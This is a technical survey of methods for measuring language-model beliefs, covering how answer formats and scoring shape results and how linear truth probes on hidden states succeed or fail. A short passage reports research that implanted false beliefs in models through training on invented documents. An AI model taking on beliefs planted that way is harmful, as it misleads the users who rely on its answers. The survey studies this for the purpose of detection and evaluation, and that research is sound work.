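Options make questions easier, and not only because a model can guess. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots with web search about the day's BBC news, once with five options and once without. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on which of three text judges graded the responses. Each judge read only the response. The gap ranged from 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for the older GPT-4o mini, but the ranking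 of the models stayed the same.

Blind guessing explains little of this gap. If a chatbot knew a share k of the answers and otherwise picked one of the five options at random, then k + (1 − k)/5 = 0.869, so k would be 0.836. Removing the options would lower its score by about three points, not 16. The options must also help in other ways, such as by letting a model rule some out or search for them by name. A judge may also reject a free answer that is almost right. Because these questions test search as well as memory, the gap could differ for facts that a model learned in training.

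A large gap also appears on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Cho, Watson and colleagues (2026) report in *No One Size Fits All* that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 49.6% of the questions correctly in the ordinary version and 80.7% in the multiple-choice version. The two scores rose slightly, to 50.9% and 83.4%, when a model first simplified the questions, and fell to 44.1% and 67.9% when it added detail to them.

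Across all 16 test sets, paraphrasing the question left GPT-4o's average accuracy almost unchanged, at 68.2% compared with 68.1%. But an average can't show whether individual labels changed, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. A researcher who wants to know whether a model believes a particular statement needs to check whether its label stays the same when the question is paraphrased.

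### "None of the above" and "I don't know"

"None of the above" and "I don't know" mean different things. The first is a claim that every listed option is wrong, and a model needs some knowledge to make it. If the options for the capital of Latvia are Tallinn, Vilnius and Minsk, a model that knows the capital is Riga should choose "none of the above", while a model that doesn't know the capital should choose "I don't know". If the prompt offers only one of these answers, a model may choose it in both cases.

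Song and colleagues ended their multiple-choice questions with the option "Something else". On grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 was right 83.7% of the time when this option was never correct and 16.7% when it always was. Llama 3 8B fell from 77.3% to 19.0% and Gemma from 67.3% to 2.0%. The models' reasoning hardly got worse, and GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on about 80% of the problems in both cases. Some models found the right number, didn't see it among the options, and recalculated until they got a number that was listed.

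GPT-4o did not have this trouble. On the deduction problems, it correctly chose "Something else" 83.7% of the time, but its reasoning was fully correct only 41.8% of the time. Presumably it often reached a wrong answer that wasn't listed either, and so chose the right option by accident. An answer of "none of the above" is therefore weak evidence that a model has reached the correct answer.

Song and colleagues did not offer "I don't know" alongside "Something else", so we can't tell from their results how often a model would have preferred "I don't know".

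### Answering at once or reasoning first

A language model writes from left to right, so reasoning can affect a label only if the reasoning comes first. Song and colleagues noticed that their models tended to pick "true" or "false" before solving the problem, so they added a version of the prompt that instructed the model to solve it first. When the label comes first, the explanation after it may only justify it. GPT-4o correctly rejected 97.0% of the wrong answers to the deduction problems, but its reasoning was correct for only 68.3% of the wrong answers. For at least 29% of them, then, it gave the right label with faulty reasoning. This is possible because a model can reject a wrong answer without finding the right one.

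Reasoning should matter less for a fact that a model can recall. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented documents to make them accept false claims. They tested six of these claims on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, having it reason for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps before answering, and it continued to accept them as the number of steps increased.

In one of the researchers' examples, the kind of task mattered more than the amount of thinking. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text containing the same claim and asked what was false, it could identify the claim as the error. The first format would give the label "true" and the second "false", and neither obviously reveals what the model believes.

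Letting only some models reason before answering can also distort comparisons between them. Xu and colleagues let large models reason and write out their answers. Seven smaller models often failed to produce a readable answer, so for these they removed the reasoning and used the probabilities of the first token. The best small model gave exactly the right set of options on 14.7% of the questions, and the weakest large one did so on 17.9%. Some of the difference between the two groups may come from the format.

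### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Many automatic tests use only the first token of an answer. They compare the probabilities of, say, "True" and "False" and take the more probable token as the label. This is fast and needs no judge, but the label can differ from the one the model would write.

The simplest cause is an answer that doesn't start with a label. Suppose a chat model is asked whether Riga is in Latvia, and its first token has the following probabilities. The last two columns show how the full answers starting with each token would turn out.

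| First token | Probability | Full answer means "true" | Full answer means "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| False | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| True | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| anything else | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A test that compares only "True" and "False" gives the label "false" by a wide margin, even though the model would write an answer meaning "true" with a probability of 0.58 and one meaning "false" with a probability of 0.37. The test ignores the 60% of cases in which the model starts a sentence such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia." Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's rule avoids this mistake by abstaining, because most of the probability is on tokens that don't match an option.

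A first token can also be misleading even when it looks like a label. "No" may be the start of "No doubt about it, Riga is in Latvia", and "True" may be the start of "True, many people think so, but they are wrong." If the model reasons before answering, the first token comes before the reasoning that determines the answer. "True", "true" and "true" with a space in front are usually different tokens, so a test that counts only one of them underestimates the label's probability.

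Reading the full answer avoids these problems but creates others. A program that searches for an option letter will mark a correct answer as wrong if it can't find the letter. Song and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes reasoned correctly but never named an option. In the main test by Suzgun and colleagues, when the program couldn't read an answer, it prompted the model again up to three times before counting the answer as an error. Of the 1,497 errors, 137 (9.2%) were of this kind, even though the model had found the right information. These were only about 1% of all answers, but such errors can be a large part of the error rate for a model with few real errors.

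An unreadable answer should count as an abstention, not as a wrong label or "unknown". A researcher who has to rely on first tokens can let the model write full answers for a sample of statements and report how often the first-token and full-answer labels match.

### Scoring the label "unknown"

Even when the labels are settled, the score depends on how a test treats "unknown". Suppose a test has 100 statements. Eighty are knowable, which means that they concern real things and are true or false. The other 20 concern invented things, so the answer key marks them as unknown. A model gives these labels:

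| | Correct | Wrong | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 knowable statements | 50 | 5 | 25 |
| 20 invented statements | 18 | 2 | (the 18 correct ones) |

Its accuracy on all 100 statements is (50 + 18)/100, or 68%. It called 57 statements true or false and was right about 50 of them, so its accuracy when it answers is 88%. The researcher then makes it choose between "true" and "false" for the 25 knowable statements it had called unknown. It gets 15 right, which brings its accuracy on the knowable statements to 65/80, or 81%.

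All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 88% measures how far a user can trust a "true" or "false" from this model. The 81% is closer to a measure of stored knowledge, but it includes lucky guesses. Fifteen out of 25 is hardly better than chance, since coin flips would get at least 15 right about 21% of the time.

In the 68% score, all 25 "unknown" labels on knowable statements count as errors. That is right if the model had the facts and was too cautious, but if it lacked them, "unknown" was an accurate report. The forced guesses suggest that it lacked most of them.

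Scores that leave out unanswered questions are hard to compare between models, because each model may be scored on different questions. Slocum and colleagues asked about events after the models' training data ended. The original model declined to answer 50% of the time and the retrained one 20%, and each reported score covers only the questions that model answered.

### Penalties for wrong answers

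If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "unknown", a model should always guess. Cho and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Kalai and others that language models produce falsehoods partly because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Penalizing wrong answers reduces the incentive to guess.

Let a correct "true" or "false" earn one point, "unknown" earn nothing and a wrong answer cost λ points. A model that is right with probability p can expect p − λ(1 − p) points from answering. This is more than zero only if

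$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, answering is worthwhile at any chance of being right. With a penalty of one point, it is worthwhile only if the probability of being right is above 0.5, and with a penalty of three points, only if it is above 0.75.

In the example, the model was right on 60% of its forced guesses. The table compares its total when it may answer "unknown" with its total when it must call every statement true or false. Calling an invented statement either true or false is always wrong.

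| Penalty | Knowable, "unknown" allowed | Knowable, forced | All 100, "unknown" allowed | All 100, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 65 | 50 | 65 |
| 1 | 45 | 50 | 43 | 30 |
| 3 | 35 | 20 | 29 | −40 |

On the knowable statements, the penalty would have to exceed 1.5 points to make "unknown" the better choice. A penalty of one point isn't enough, because 0.6 is above the threshold of 0.5. Once the test includes invented statements, guessing does much worse, and a penalty of one point is enough. The incentive to answer "unknown" therefore depends on the mix of statements as well as on the rule.

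A penalty can change a model's answers only if the prompt states it or training applies it. A penalty added afterwards changes the score but not the labels. Stating the penalty in the prompt also tells the model which threshold to apply. For the threshold of 0.7 we used earlier for the three labels, the right penalty is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 points. Whether a model can follow such an instruction depends on how well it can judge its own chance of being right. A very large penalty is a problem because a model can avoid a negative score by calling everything unknown.

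### Weighting a correlation by the share of answers

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad account for abstentions by multiplying the MCC by the share of statements that received a label, as described earlier. Abstaining therefore raises the score only if the MCC on the labeled statements increases enough to offset the smaller share.

This weight applies to abstentions but not to the label "unknown", so counting "unknown" as an abstention can change the score a lot. Suppose the 80 knowable statements in the example are half true and half false, and the errors are spread as evenly as possible. If "unknown" counts as a label, the model has labelled everything and its MCC is 0.57. If "unknown" counts as an abstention, the MCC on the 57 remaining statements is 0.76, and the weighted score is 0.76 × 0.57, or about 0.44. The second method gives the model no credit for recognising 18 of the 20 invented things.

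Another flaw of the weighted MCC is that abstaining improves the score of a method that does worse than chance. Such a method has a negative MCC, and abstaining brings its weighted score closer to zero. The chat version of Mistral 7B had an MCC of −0.06 on the word definitions, so abstaining at random would have improved its weighted score.

### The three scoring modes of TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) shows how much the choice of scoring can matter within a single test. It uses 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, such as "What happens if you smash a mirror?", and scores models in three ways.

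In the main mode, the model writes a sentence, and a person rates whether it is truthful and whether it is informative. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that answered "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness. The informativeness rating is meant to identify such a model. By these standards, the model in the example above would be truthful on 93 of 100 statements, because it made only seven false assertions, but both truthful and informative on only 50.

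The second mode replaces the human rater with GPT-judge, a version of GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues trained to classify answers as true or false. Its input is the question and the answer, without any separate reasoning. Its labels matched the human ratings 90% to 96% of the time for models whose answers were not in its training data. A similar model rates informativeness.

In the multiple-choice mode, a program computes how likely the model is to produce each of several true and false reference answers, without having it write one. The score is the true answers' share of the total likelihood. If two true answers have likelihoods of 0.02 and 0.01 and two false ones have 0.05 and 0.02, the score is 0.03/0.10, or 0.30. The model isn't shown the answers as a list, so it can't compare them, and it can't answer "I don't know". Each extra token lowers an answer's likelihood, so a careful true answer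 can be less likely than a short false one because of length alone.

How truthful the 2021 models appeared depended heavily on the mode. In the main mode, the best model, GPT-3 with a helpful prompt, was truthful on 58% of the questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. In the multiple-choice mode, no model did significantly better than chance. These scores are now only of historical interest, but a TruthfulQA score is still hard to interpret without knowing the scoring mode.

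### Format changes probe readings too

A probe doesn't need a written answer, so it avoids the problems of option order and unreadable text. But the surrounding text still affects a statement's hidden states. Researchers often train probes on plain sentences, without the special markers that enclose each message a chat model receives and show whose turn it is.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether probes trained on plain statements still work on new statements inside a chat message. In Qwen 3 8B, the probe at layer 24 had an AUROC of 0.99. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe at layer 56 reached 0.92, slightly below the about 0.98 possible without a change of format. But between layers 24 and 30 of the Llama model, the probe did no better than chance. If they had tested only those layers, they might have concluded that the model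 did not distinguish true from false statements in conversation. They report some results for both layer 30 and layer 56, and those from layer 56 deserve more weight.

The chat format also shifted the probe's scores at the layers where the probe worked. Such a shift can make a fixed cut-off useless even if the AUROC stays high, so Sturgeon and colleagues compare groups of statements within the same format and do not interpret the raw scores.

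The score may also depend on whether the statement appears in the user's message or the model's reply, since a model might represent a user's claim differently from its own. Sturgeon and colleagues placed each statement in the user's message, while Slocum and colleagues placed it in the model's reply. When Sturgeon and colleagues rescored their statements in the model's reply, their results did not change significantly. This suggests that their comparisons between groups do not depend on the placement, although the scores of individual statements could still have changed.

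## Reading true and false from hidden states

To build a truth probe, a researcher runs statements labelled true or false through a language model, saves one hidden state for each, and trains the probe to predict the labels from the hidden states. The model itself does not change. Training the probe is easy, but it is much harder to find out whether it responds to truth or to something else that correlated with truth in the training statements.

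### Statements, token and layer

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) designed the experiment that later studies followed. They collected true statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts, and made most of the false ones by swapping in a wrong value at random, so that hydrogen's atomic number became 34. They then trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's hidden states. They trained it on five of the subjects and tested it on the sixth, because a classifier can do well on a familiar subject by learning details specific to it. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* and got nearly the same results. With Llama 2 7B, accuracy on the unseen subject averaged 83% at the 16th of the 32 layers and 73% at the last.

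A statement has a hidden state for every token at every layer, so the researcher also has to choose which one to save. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, narrowed the choice with an experiment called patching. They gave Llama 2 13B the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and had it judge whether this was true. They then replaced one hidden state at a time with the state from the same position in a prompt about Toronto, which is in Canada. If a replacement moved the model's answer towards "TRUE", that hidden state affected the judgement.

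Some of the influential states were at the city's name, and others were at the end of the input, just before the model answered. A third group was at the statement's last word and the full stop after it, where the model had processed the whole statement but hadn't started to answer. Marks and Tegmark took their hidden states from the full stop, at layer 15. When they used the last word instead, the states sometimes grouped by that word, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

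In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) chose the layer at which true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group, which was layer 12 in Llama 3 8B. But no single layer is best for every kind of statement. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that true and false statements become separable in early layers for simple facts, but much later for equations such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" and statements that require counting. It is therefore safer to train a probe at every layer and choose between them using statements kept out of both the training and the final test.

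### The mean-difference probe and logistic regression

The simplest way to find a truth direction is to subtract one average from another. Let μ⁺ be the mean hidden state of the true training statements, μ⁻ the mean of the false ones, and m the point halfway between them. Marks and Tegmark's mean-difference probe, which they call a mass-mean probe, is

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(x) = \sigma\big(\theta^\top (x - m)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

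Here x is the hidden state of a new statement, and the probe labels the statement true if p(x) is above 0.5. Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates, with μ⁺ = (2, 1) and μ⁻ = (0, 1). Then θ = (2, 0) and m = (1, 1). A statement at (1.8, 1.2) has a score of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so p(x) = σ(1.6) ≈ 0.83 and the probe labels it true.

Logistic regression, a standard method that predates language models, instead searches for the direction that best predicts the labels. With yᵢ = 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, it minimises

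$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \Big[ y_i \log \sigma(\theta^\top x_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(\theta^\top x_i)\big)\Big]$$

A statement with a predicted probability of 0.83 adds 0.18 to this sum if it is true and 1.78 if it is false, so confident mistakes add the most.

Marks and Tegmark argue that logistic regression can miss the direction along which a model represents truth. Suppose the statements also differ in some other way, such as formality, and the direction for formality is not at right angles to the direction for truth. Logistic regression will tilt away from the truth direction to cancel the effect of formality, which helps it classify similar statements. The mean difference, θ, isn't tilted in this way. For test statements from the same source as the training statements, Marks and Tegmark correct for such effects separately by replacing θᵀ with θᵀΣ⁻¹, where Σ describes how the hidden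 states vary around the mean of their own group.

They tested the difference by editing hidden states. They gave Llama 2 false statements about Spanish words and added each probe's direction to the states near the end of the statement. On their scale, 0 means the edit had no effect, and 1 means the model called the false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13B model, with probes trained on city statements and their negations, the mean-difference direction scored 0.85 and the logistic regression direction scored 0.33, although both probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

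This is evidence that the model uses the direction, but it doesn't establish what the direction represents. Marks and Tegmark also computed a mean-difference direction from ordinary text with likely and unlikely endings. The text contained no true or false statements. This direction was a poor guide to truth overall, but it scored 0.70 in the same editing test. That may be because likely translations are usually correct, but Marks and Tegmark count the result among those they cannot explain.

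### What goes wrong with "not"

The best-known objection to truth probes comes from Levinstein and Herrmann, who rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes and found that they failed on negated sentences. Most of the probes trained only on plain statements did worse than chance on negated ones. A probe guessing at random would be right about half the time, so these must have responded to something that correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

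The two-coordinate example shows how this can happen. The table adds two groups of negated statements and applies the probe trained on the plain statements. The probe's score is 2(x₁ − 1), where x₁ is the first coordinate.

| Group and example | Mean hidden state | Score | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, true: Riga is in Latvia | (2, 1) | +2 | true |
| Plain, false: Riga is in Estonia | (0, 1) | −2 | false |
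| Negated, true: Riga is not in Estonia | (0, 3) | −2 | false |
| Negated, false: Riga is not in Latvia | (2, 3) | +2 | true |

The probe is right about every plain statement and wrong about every negated one. In this example, the first coordinate shows whether the city and the country match, and the second shows whether the sentence contains "not". Marks and Tegmark suggest that real models have a similar feature, which they call "close association".

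Adding the negated statements to the training data doesn't help here. The mean of the true groups is (1, 2), and so is the mean of the false groups, so θ is (0, 0) and the probe can't tell any statements apart. Logistic regression fails too, because no straight line separates both true groups from both false groups. A high first coordinate still indicates "true" in a plain statement and "false" in a negated one, but a classifier can use this only if it also takes into account whether the statement is negated.

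### Two directions instead of one

Bürger and colleagues call the difference between plain and negated statements polarity. They describe a hidden state a as

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where μ is the average for statements of that topic and polarity, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both polarities. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, reverses when the statement is negated.

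According to this formula, half the difference between the true and false means is t_G + t_P for plain statements and t_G − t_P for negated ones. In the example, these are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so t_P is (1, 0) and t_G is (0, 0). The example therefore has no general truth direction, and a probe would need each statement's polarity to separate true statements from false ones.

Bürger and colleagues found that real hidden states do contain a general direction. We can add one to the example by giving each state a third coordinate, which is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. Then t_G is (0, 0, ½) and t_P is (1, 0, 0). A probe trained only on plain statements has θ = (2, 0, 1), and it still mislabels the negated ones because the first coordinate outweighs the third. A probe trained on all four groups pooled together now has θ = (0, 0, 1) and labels every group correctly. So it helps to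 also train on negated versions of the same facts.

Bürger and colleagues' classifier scores statements along t_G and uses a separate estimate of polarity to adjust the cut-off. It was right 93.9% of the time on topics left out of training. Ordinary logistic regression, trained on the same mix of plain and negated statements, reached 94.5%, so most of the improvement on new topics seems to come from training on both kinds. The new classifier did better on statements joined by "and" or "or" (75.1% against 70.2%) when the training contained no such statements.

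Poulis and colleagues think the two-direction account describes one stage of the model's processing. In Llama 3.1 8B, their probe for plain city statements was almost perfect from layer 4 on. But between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. By the middle layers it worked on both kinds of statement. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had looked, each explained about a third, and after that the general direction explained more than the polarity-sensitive one.

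How well a probe works depends on the model's training as well as the layer. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports results for probes trained on the hidden states of two base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, as they processed simple statements. The probes separated true from false negated statements in the wrong direction, by 1.28 and 1.43 standard deviations. After the developers had fine-tuned the models on example responses, the same kind of probe separated the statements in the right direction, by 0.69 and 3.05 standard deviations. The lack of fine-tuning might explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, since they used a base model. The change between early and middle layers doesn't explain it, because they used late layers.

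Their objection therefore holds for many probes but not all. It also still applies outside simple lists of facts. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that negation hurt probes' performance on medical questions, while switching between formal and informal wording did little harm.

Negated statements also help test whether a probe only detects likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the country that Llama 2 70B finds most likely is France, which makes the statement false. The correlation between truth and log-probability was 0.85 for plain city statements and −0.63 for negated ones. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some data sets of this kind, whereas truth probes for their larger models usually transferred well. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks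 the effect of wording with a classifier that received the words of the same statements but no hidden states. The classifier was close to chance on most of the data sets, so the probes can't have relied on wording alone.

One comparison in that paper is much less favourable. In the 13B model, a probe trained on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" correctly classified only 7% of statements that used "smaller" instead. The figure for the 70B model was 55%, barely better than guessing.

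### Training without an answer key

Every probe described so far needs labels, which people can supply only for questions they can answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that doesn't need labels. It uses the idea that a statement and its opposite can't both be true.

For each question, the researcher makes two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and saves a hidden state for each. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word, so the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states and the average "No" state from all the "No" states. A linear probe then turns the two states into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises the sum of two losses:

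$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve this by answering 0.5 to everything, so the confidence loss penalises that. The table shows three pairs of probabilities.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
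| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The total stays the same if p⁺ and p⁻ are swapped for every question, so CCS sorts the questions into two groups without showing which group has the answer "yes". Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment scored higher. Across five models and ten data sets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels.

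Later tests were less encouraging. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA 30B with simple facts and their negations, the loss fell almost to zero but the accuracy was only between 50% and 57%. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could return p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if a question has an even number of letters, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 if it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so both losses are zero even though the probe tracks the number of letters rather than what the model knows.

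Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the proof shows only that such probes exist, not that training will find them. They therefore ran experiments on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt gave the opinion of someone called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Two other methods that use no labels made the same mistakes, so the problem isn't unique to CCS but arises because such methods find whatever feature is most prominent.

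Burns argued in 2022 that a model probably has only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could find them all and pick out the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing what many different people and groups believe would help a model predict internet text. Their argument is plausible, but their experiments don't establish it because, as they acknowledge, the probe might have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the proposed answer.

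Logistic regression with labels worked well in all of these experiments. Labels specify which feature to learn, which consistency alone does not do. But the original difficulty remains, because people can't label questions they can't answer.

### More realistic statements

Random false statements may make a probe's task too easy. Azaria and Mitchell's data include "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which a model is unlikely to write by mistake. Servedio and colleagues built a harder set using false statements that were plausible to the model, as measured by perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. They kept a false statement only if its perplexity was less than 1.1 times that of the true version, and they left out facts that the model seemed not to have learned.

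The probes generalized fairly well to unseen subjects. For Llama 2 7B at layer 16, average accuracy on these subjects was 74% with the original training statements and 77% with the new ones, down from 83% on the original test.

Probes did much worse on sentences that the models had written. Servedio and colleagues asked each model the same trivia questions ten times and kept those it got right about half the time. GPT-4o mini compared each answer with the answer key. Probes trained and tested on these answers were right only 55% to 60% of the time on average, for both models and at every layer. Servedio and colleagues conclude that probes of this kind are inadequate for checking a model's own statements in practice.

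Their choice of questions may also explain the low scores. They assume that a model that answers a question sometimes right and sometimes wrong has some knowledge of the fact. But a model may also be right half the time because it is undecided between two answers, in which case it has no belief for a probe to read. We can't tell from the low scores whether the probe misses the model's knowledge or the model has none. Either way, the probe doesn't help a user with the questions on which the model is unreliable. The two models, Llama 2 7B and OPT 6.7B, were already old in 2025, and stronger models might give better results.

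### Training on many kinds of data

Probes also lose accuracy when the task changes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a logistic regression probe on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. It was right 82% of the time on new TruthfulQA questions but only 54% on eight other data sets.

Liu and colleagues then trained probes on more than 40 data sets, from trivia to descriptions of restaurants, and tested them on types of task left out of the training. Accuracy rose to about 70% with Llama 2 7B and reached 77% with Mistral 7B. The variety of data sets mattered more than the number of examples from each, since ten examples per data set worked about as well as 800. Retraining the whole Llama model to judge correctness gave 78%, which they treat as a rough upper limit for a probe.

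*The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a later study, helps explain why variety in the training data matters. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored below chance on HaluEval, a collection of passages with right and wrong answers, with an AUROC between 0.18 and 0.47. A probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, and its direction was almost at right angles to the TruthfulQA direction. The hidden states contained the information, but the TruthfulQA probes used the wrong direction to read it. Training on several data sets at once raised the AUROC on other tasks by 23 to 42 points in three chat models, but by about five points at most in the much older GPT-2 models. More varied training data therefore can't make up for information that a model doesn't represent.

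Liu and colleagues see their results as a sign that models have one universal boundary between true and false. The results show that something carries over between tasks, but not necessarily a single direction. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports a test that limited probes to the most important directions in the hidden states. A few dozen directions were nearly enough for new questions from TriviaQA, the data set used in training. The probes needed about 256 directions for questions about obscure subjects, and did no better than chance on them with 16 or fewer. A direction that works well on familiar questions may therefore miss much of what a probe needs for unfamiliar ones.

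### Separating the judgement from the answer

Many probes read a hidden state just before the model answers a question about a statement. That state may contain both the model's judgement and the word it is about to write. If a researcher changes "Is the proposed answer correct?" to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the judgement should stay the same, but the word should switch, for example from "Yes" to "No". A probe trained on the first question may fail on the second because it has partly learned to detect the word.

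Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, published a remedy in October 2026. They first train a mean-difference probe, w, on the ordinary question. They then show the model the same answers under different instructions, and subtract one hidden state from the other for each answer. Because the answer is the same, the differences should come from the instructions. A standard calculation finds the few directions along which these differences vary most, usually about eight, and collects them in a matrix E. The corrected probe is

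$$w' = (I - EE^\top)\,w$$

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by I − EEᵀ removes the part of w that lies along those directions and leaves the rest.

In the three-coordinate example, suppose the third coordinate is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and the first is 2 when the model is about to write "Yes" and 0 when it is about to write "No".

| Proposed answer | "Is it correct?" | "Is it incorrect?" | Difference |
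|---|---|---|---|
| right | (2, 1, 1) | (0, 3, 1) | (2, −2, 0) |
| wrong | (0, 1, 0) | (2, 3, 0) | (−2, −2, 0) |

The average difference is (0, −2, 0). Subtracting it leaves (2, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0), so the differences vary only along the first coordinate, and E is the direction (1, 0, 0). The original probe, w = (2, 0, 1), fails on the second question. Removing its first coordinate gives w′ = (0, 0, 1), which works on both questions.

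On real tasks, the method recovered most of the performance that probes lost when the question changed. The table gives AUROCs for probes trained on the ordinary question and tested on the negated one.

| Judgement | Original probe | Corrected probe |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer correct? | 0.650 | 0.802 |
| Does one statement follow from another? | 0.504 | 0.827 |
| Is the response safe? | 0.480 | 0.891 |

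Jang and colleagues calculated E for each task using only negated questions from the other tasks, so the correction seems to capture something general about negated questions.

Only E is "label-free", since the original probe still needs an answer key. If a researcher also has labels for a second response format, a simpler method does about as well. The corrected probe's AUROC was 0.741 before the model received any question about an answer and 0.812 afterward. The model seems to form part of its judgement only when asked, so the probe may measure what the model concludes at that point rather than a belief it already held.

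### A sentence that no probe can label correctly

In *Truth is not a direction* (July 2026), Jansma argued that no truth probe can be right about everything. The argument adapts the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for all of its own sentences.

1. A truth probe labels every sentence either true or false.
2. English can describe the probe and the labels it gives.
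3. English therefore contains the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." Call it S.
4. S is true exactly when the probe labels it false.
5. A perfect probe labels a sentence true exactly when it is true.
6. A perfect probe would therefore label S true exactly when it labels S false, which is impossible.

The argument is sound if S has a truth value, but it rules out only perfect probes. A probe could mislabel S and still be right about every sentence on cities. Jansma accepts that truth probes work surprisingly well in simple cases, and built one for a small Qwen model that correctly labelled 94% of 36 test sentences. The probe's scores for paradoxical sentences were erratic, but it correctly labelled "This sentence is written in English", so self-reference alone isn't enough to cause a problem.

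Despite the title, the argument applies equally to a large neural network, a person or a model's written answers, because it doesn't rely on any property of directions. For example, no model can correctly answer "true" or "false" to "You will call this sentence false." The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer self-reports to probes.

Replacing the two labels with a score between 0 and 1 helps only partly. "This sentence is not true" could score ½, the solution to x = 1 − x. But as Jansma points out, "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" has no stable score. If it scores below 0.5, it is true and should score 1. If it scores 0.5 or more, it is false and should score 0.

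The argument matters even less for research on beliefs, because a belief can be false. If a probe correctly reports that the model believes S is false, then S is true and the model is mistaken, which isn't a contradiction. Even a probe for truth can avoid mislabelling S if it is allowed to abstain. If it returns no label, S is false, but the probe hasn't made an error.

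## Probes with a third label for what the model does not know

A mean-difference probe must label every statement true or false. This includes statements about the invented city of Staakess, for which neither label can correctly describe what a model believes.

A score near 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe is bad at telling true statements from false ones in that part of the hidden-state space, so treating such scores as "unknown" is unreliable. Statements about invented names also often don't score close to 0.5. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let a mean-difference probe reject statements that did not clearly fit one label, and counted each rejection as "unknown". The probe still labelled 79% of the statements about invented cities true in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and 79% of them false in the base version of Gemma 7B.

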